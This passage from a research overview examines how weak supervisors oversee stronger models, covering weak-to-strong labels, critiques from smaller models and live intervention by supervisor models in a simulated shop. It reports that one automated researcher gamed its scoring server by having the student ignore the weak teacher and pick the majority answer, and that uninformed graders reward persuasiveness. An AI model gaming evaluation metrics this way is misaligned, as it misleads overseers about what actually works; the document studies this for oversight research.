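Human evaluators in the original study did approve more wrong answers after the model was trained, and Chandna and colleagues didn't repeat that part. Whether ordinary RLHF has this effect is now in doubt. Together, the two studies are still informative about supervisors who lack the answer. A grader that can't see the facts can reward little except persuasiveness. The main difference between a student that learned the task and one that didn't was whether both the grader and the student were given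 the story. An experiment in which the teacher always has a correct solution would miss this problem.

### Labels from a weaker model

In weak-to-strong generalization, which Burns and colleagues introduced in 2023, a weak model labels training examples and a stronger model learns from the labels. The strong model can outperform its teacher because it already has much of the necessary knowledge and mainly needs the labels to learn what the task is. The weak model stands in for people who supervise a system more capable than themselves.

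Anthropic's *Automated Alignment Researchers* (2026) describes a search for better methods, using a 0.5-billion-parameter teacher and a 4-billion-parameter student. Two researchers spent a week adjusting four known methods and recovered 23% of the performance gap, measured here from the weak teacher's level. Nine copies of Claude Opus 4.6 then worked on the problem for five days and recovered 97%.

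The improvement carried over unevenly to new tasks. The best method recovered 94% of the gap in mathematics and 47% in coding, while the second-best method reduced coding performance. When Anthropic tried the best method on Claude Sonnet 4, a much stronger student, it found no statistically significant improvement.

The weak teacher had no answer key, but the search for methods depended on one, because each copy of Claude could submit its ideas to a server that used the correct answers to calculate the share of the gap recovered. One copy found that the most common answer to a mathematics problem was usually right, so it told the student to choose that answer and ignored the teacher. Anthropic caught and disqualified such entries. People who supervise a model beyond their own ability wouldn't have these scores for tasks they can't check, so they would have to choose a method on tasks they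 can check and hope that it works on the others.

### Critiques from a weaker model

A weak supervisor may find it easier to suggest what to check than to give the right answer. In *Weak Critics Make Strong Learners* (Jin, Li and colleagues, 2026), a small model commented on a larger model's answer, which the larger model then revised. The critic had no answer key and commented on both right and wrong answers. The table shows the percentage accuracy for a single attempt and the percentage of problems answered correctly at least once in 16 attempts. IFEval tests whether a model follows precise instructions.

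| Task | Alone, one attempt | With critic, one attempt | Alone, any of 16 | With critic, any of 16 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPQA Diamond | 50.5 | 52.0 | 83.8 | 90.4 |
| IFEval | 61.6 | 72.1 | 77.8 | 90.8 |
| AIME 2024 and 2025 | 71.7 | 75.0 | 86.7 | 90.0 |

The critic could solve only 40% of the AIME problems itself, and the student's gains on AIME amount to two problems out of 60. The larger gains in the last column are useful only if something, such as a verifier, can pick out the right answer among the 16.

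The student revises its answer in every attempt with a critic but never when working alone, so the experiment can't separate the value of the critiques from that of a second try. In another condition, Jin and colleagues took a critique that had led the student to abandon a right answer, where they could find one, and used it for all 16 attempts at the problem. The student still solved 88.0% of IFEval, which preserved most of the gain, but it solved 83.3% of GPQA Diamond, slightly less than without a critic. Revising may therefore account for much of the benefit in following instructions, while the content of the critique seems to matter more on science questions. Reusing one critique also makes the 16 attempts more alike, which could lower both figures.

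Jin and colleagues then used critiques to train students by on-policy self-distillation, giving the critique to the teacher as a hint. Average accuracy without a critic rose from 61.6% to 68.7% on IFEval. On 121 GPQA questions, a smaller student improved from 38.2% to 42.7% at its best point, but fell back to 39.3% by the end of training.

Jin and colleagues kept a critique for training only if the student's revised answer was correct and the critique also seemed relevant and useful. They present their method as suited to cases where reliable labels may not exist, yet this filter requires known correct answers. The filtering therefore removed many of the weak critic's mistakes before the student could learn from them. Training on unfiltered critiques would show more clearly what a supervisor without the correct answers could achieve.

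### Stepping in while an agent works

*ReplayRCA* (Canale and Soulis, 2026) tested supervisors that must decide during a task whether anything is wrong. The agents work in a simulated online shop, where they compensate customers for late deliveries, handle product recalls and record damaged stock. Before each irreversible action, such as a refund or an email, the supervisor sees the work so far and can replace the action with another, but only once per task. It isn't told whether the agent would succeed without intervention.

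To measure the effect of stepping in, the researchers restored the shop to its earlier state, let the agent continue five times from the supervisor's action and five times from its own, and took the difference in success rates. The retry baseline matters because failed runs restarted at a random step with the agent's own action succeeded 27.7% of the time.

Five models supervised 87 runs, 62 heading for failure and 25 for success. The net score in the table is the average effect over all runs, minus 5 points for each time the supervisor stepped in.

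| Supervisor | Effect on failing runs, points | False alarms | Net damage prevented, points |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.8 Flash | +45.5 | 2 of 25 | +29.1 |
| DeepSeek V4.1 Flash | +43.5 | 3 of 25 | +27.5 |
| Claude Haiku 5.5 | +35.5 | 1 of 25 | +21.7 |
| GPT-6 Luna | +32.9 | 8 of 25 | +19.7 |
| GPT-6.1 Sol | +30.6 | 3 of 25 | +18.1 |

These supervisors lacked the answer, but they weren't necessarily weaker than the agents. DeepSeek V4.1 Flash was also the agent in 41 of the 62 failing runs, so it was mostly correcting itself. It corrected itself far more successfully than most models in the earlier experiments on self-feedback. It also wrote almost 80,000 tokens per run while checking the agent's actions, and the baseline doesn't control for this extra computation.

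Four of the five models also reviewed the same failed runs afterwards. They saw the whole run, knew that it had failed and could replace an action at any step. With these advantages, GPT-6.1 Sol's effect was 45.2 points, compared with 30.6 during live supervision. For the other three models, the effects of reviewing and live supervision didn't differ significantly. During live supervision, GPT-6.1 Sol often stepped in early to make the agent read a document or an order, but the agent could still make the same mistake later.

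Knowing that the run had failed helped much less than giving teachers an answer key did on the Linguini puzzles, where the key more than doubled the student's accuracy. One likely reason is that a supervisor in the shop can often work out the right action from the company's policies and the customer's records. The people who researched surgery and contract law for 20 minutes had much more trouble finding the evidence they needed.

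Supervisors stepped in on almost all of the failing runs, but the test included only clear cases. It used failures only if the agent rarely succeeded when restarted, and successes only if the agent nearly always succeeded again. Real agents' work probably includes more borderline cases, so supervisors could miss more errors and raise more false alarms.

Most real tasks may also succeed without help, so false alarms could matter more than they do here. On the scores above, GPT-6 Luna, which raised the most false alarms, would do more harm than good only if fewer than about 3% of runs would fail without help. The threshold is so low because Luna's false alarms almost never spoiled the work. Luna usually just replaced one refund or email with another, and the agent still finished the task. On a two-option question about surgery, by contrast, an overseer that overturns a right answer always makes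 the result wrong.
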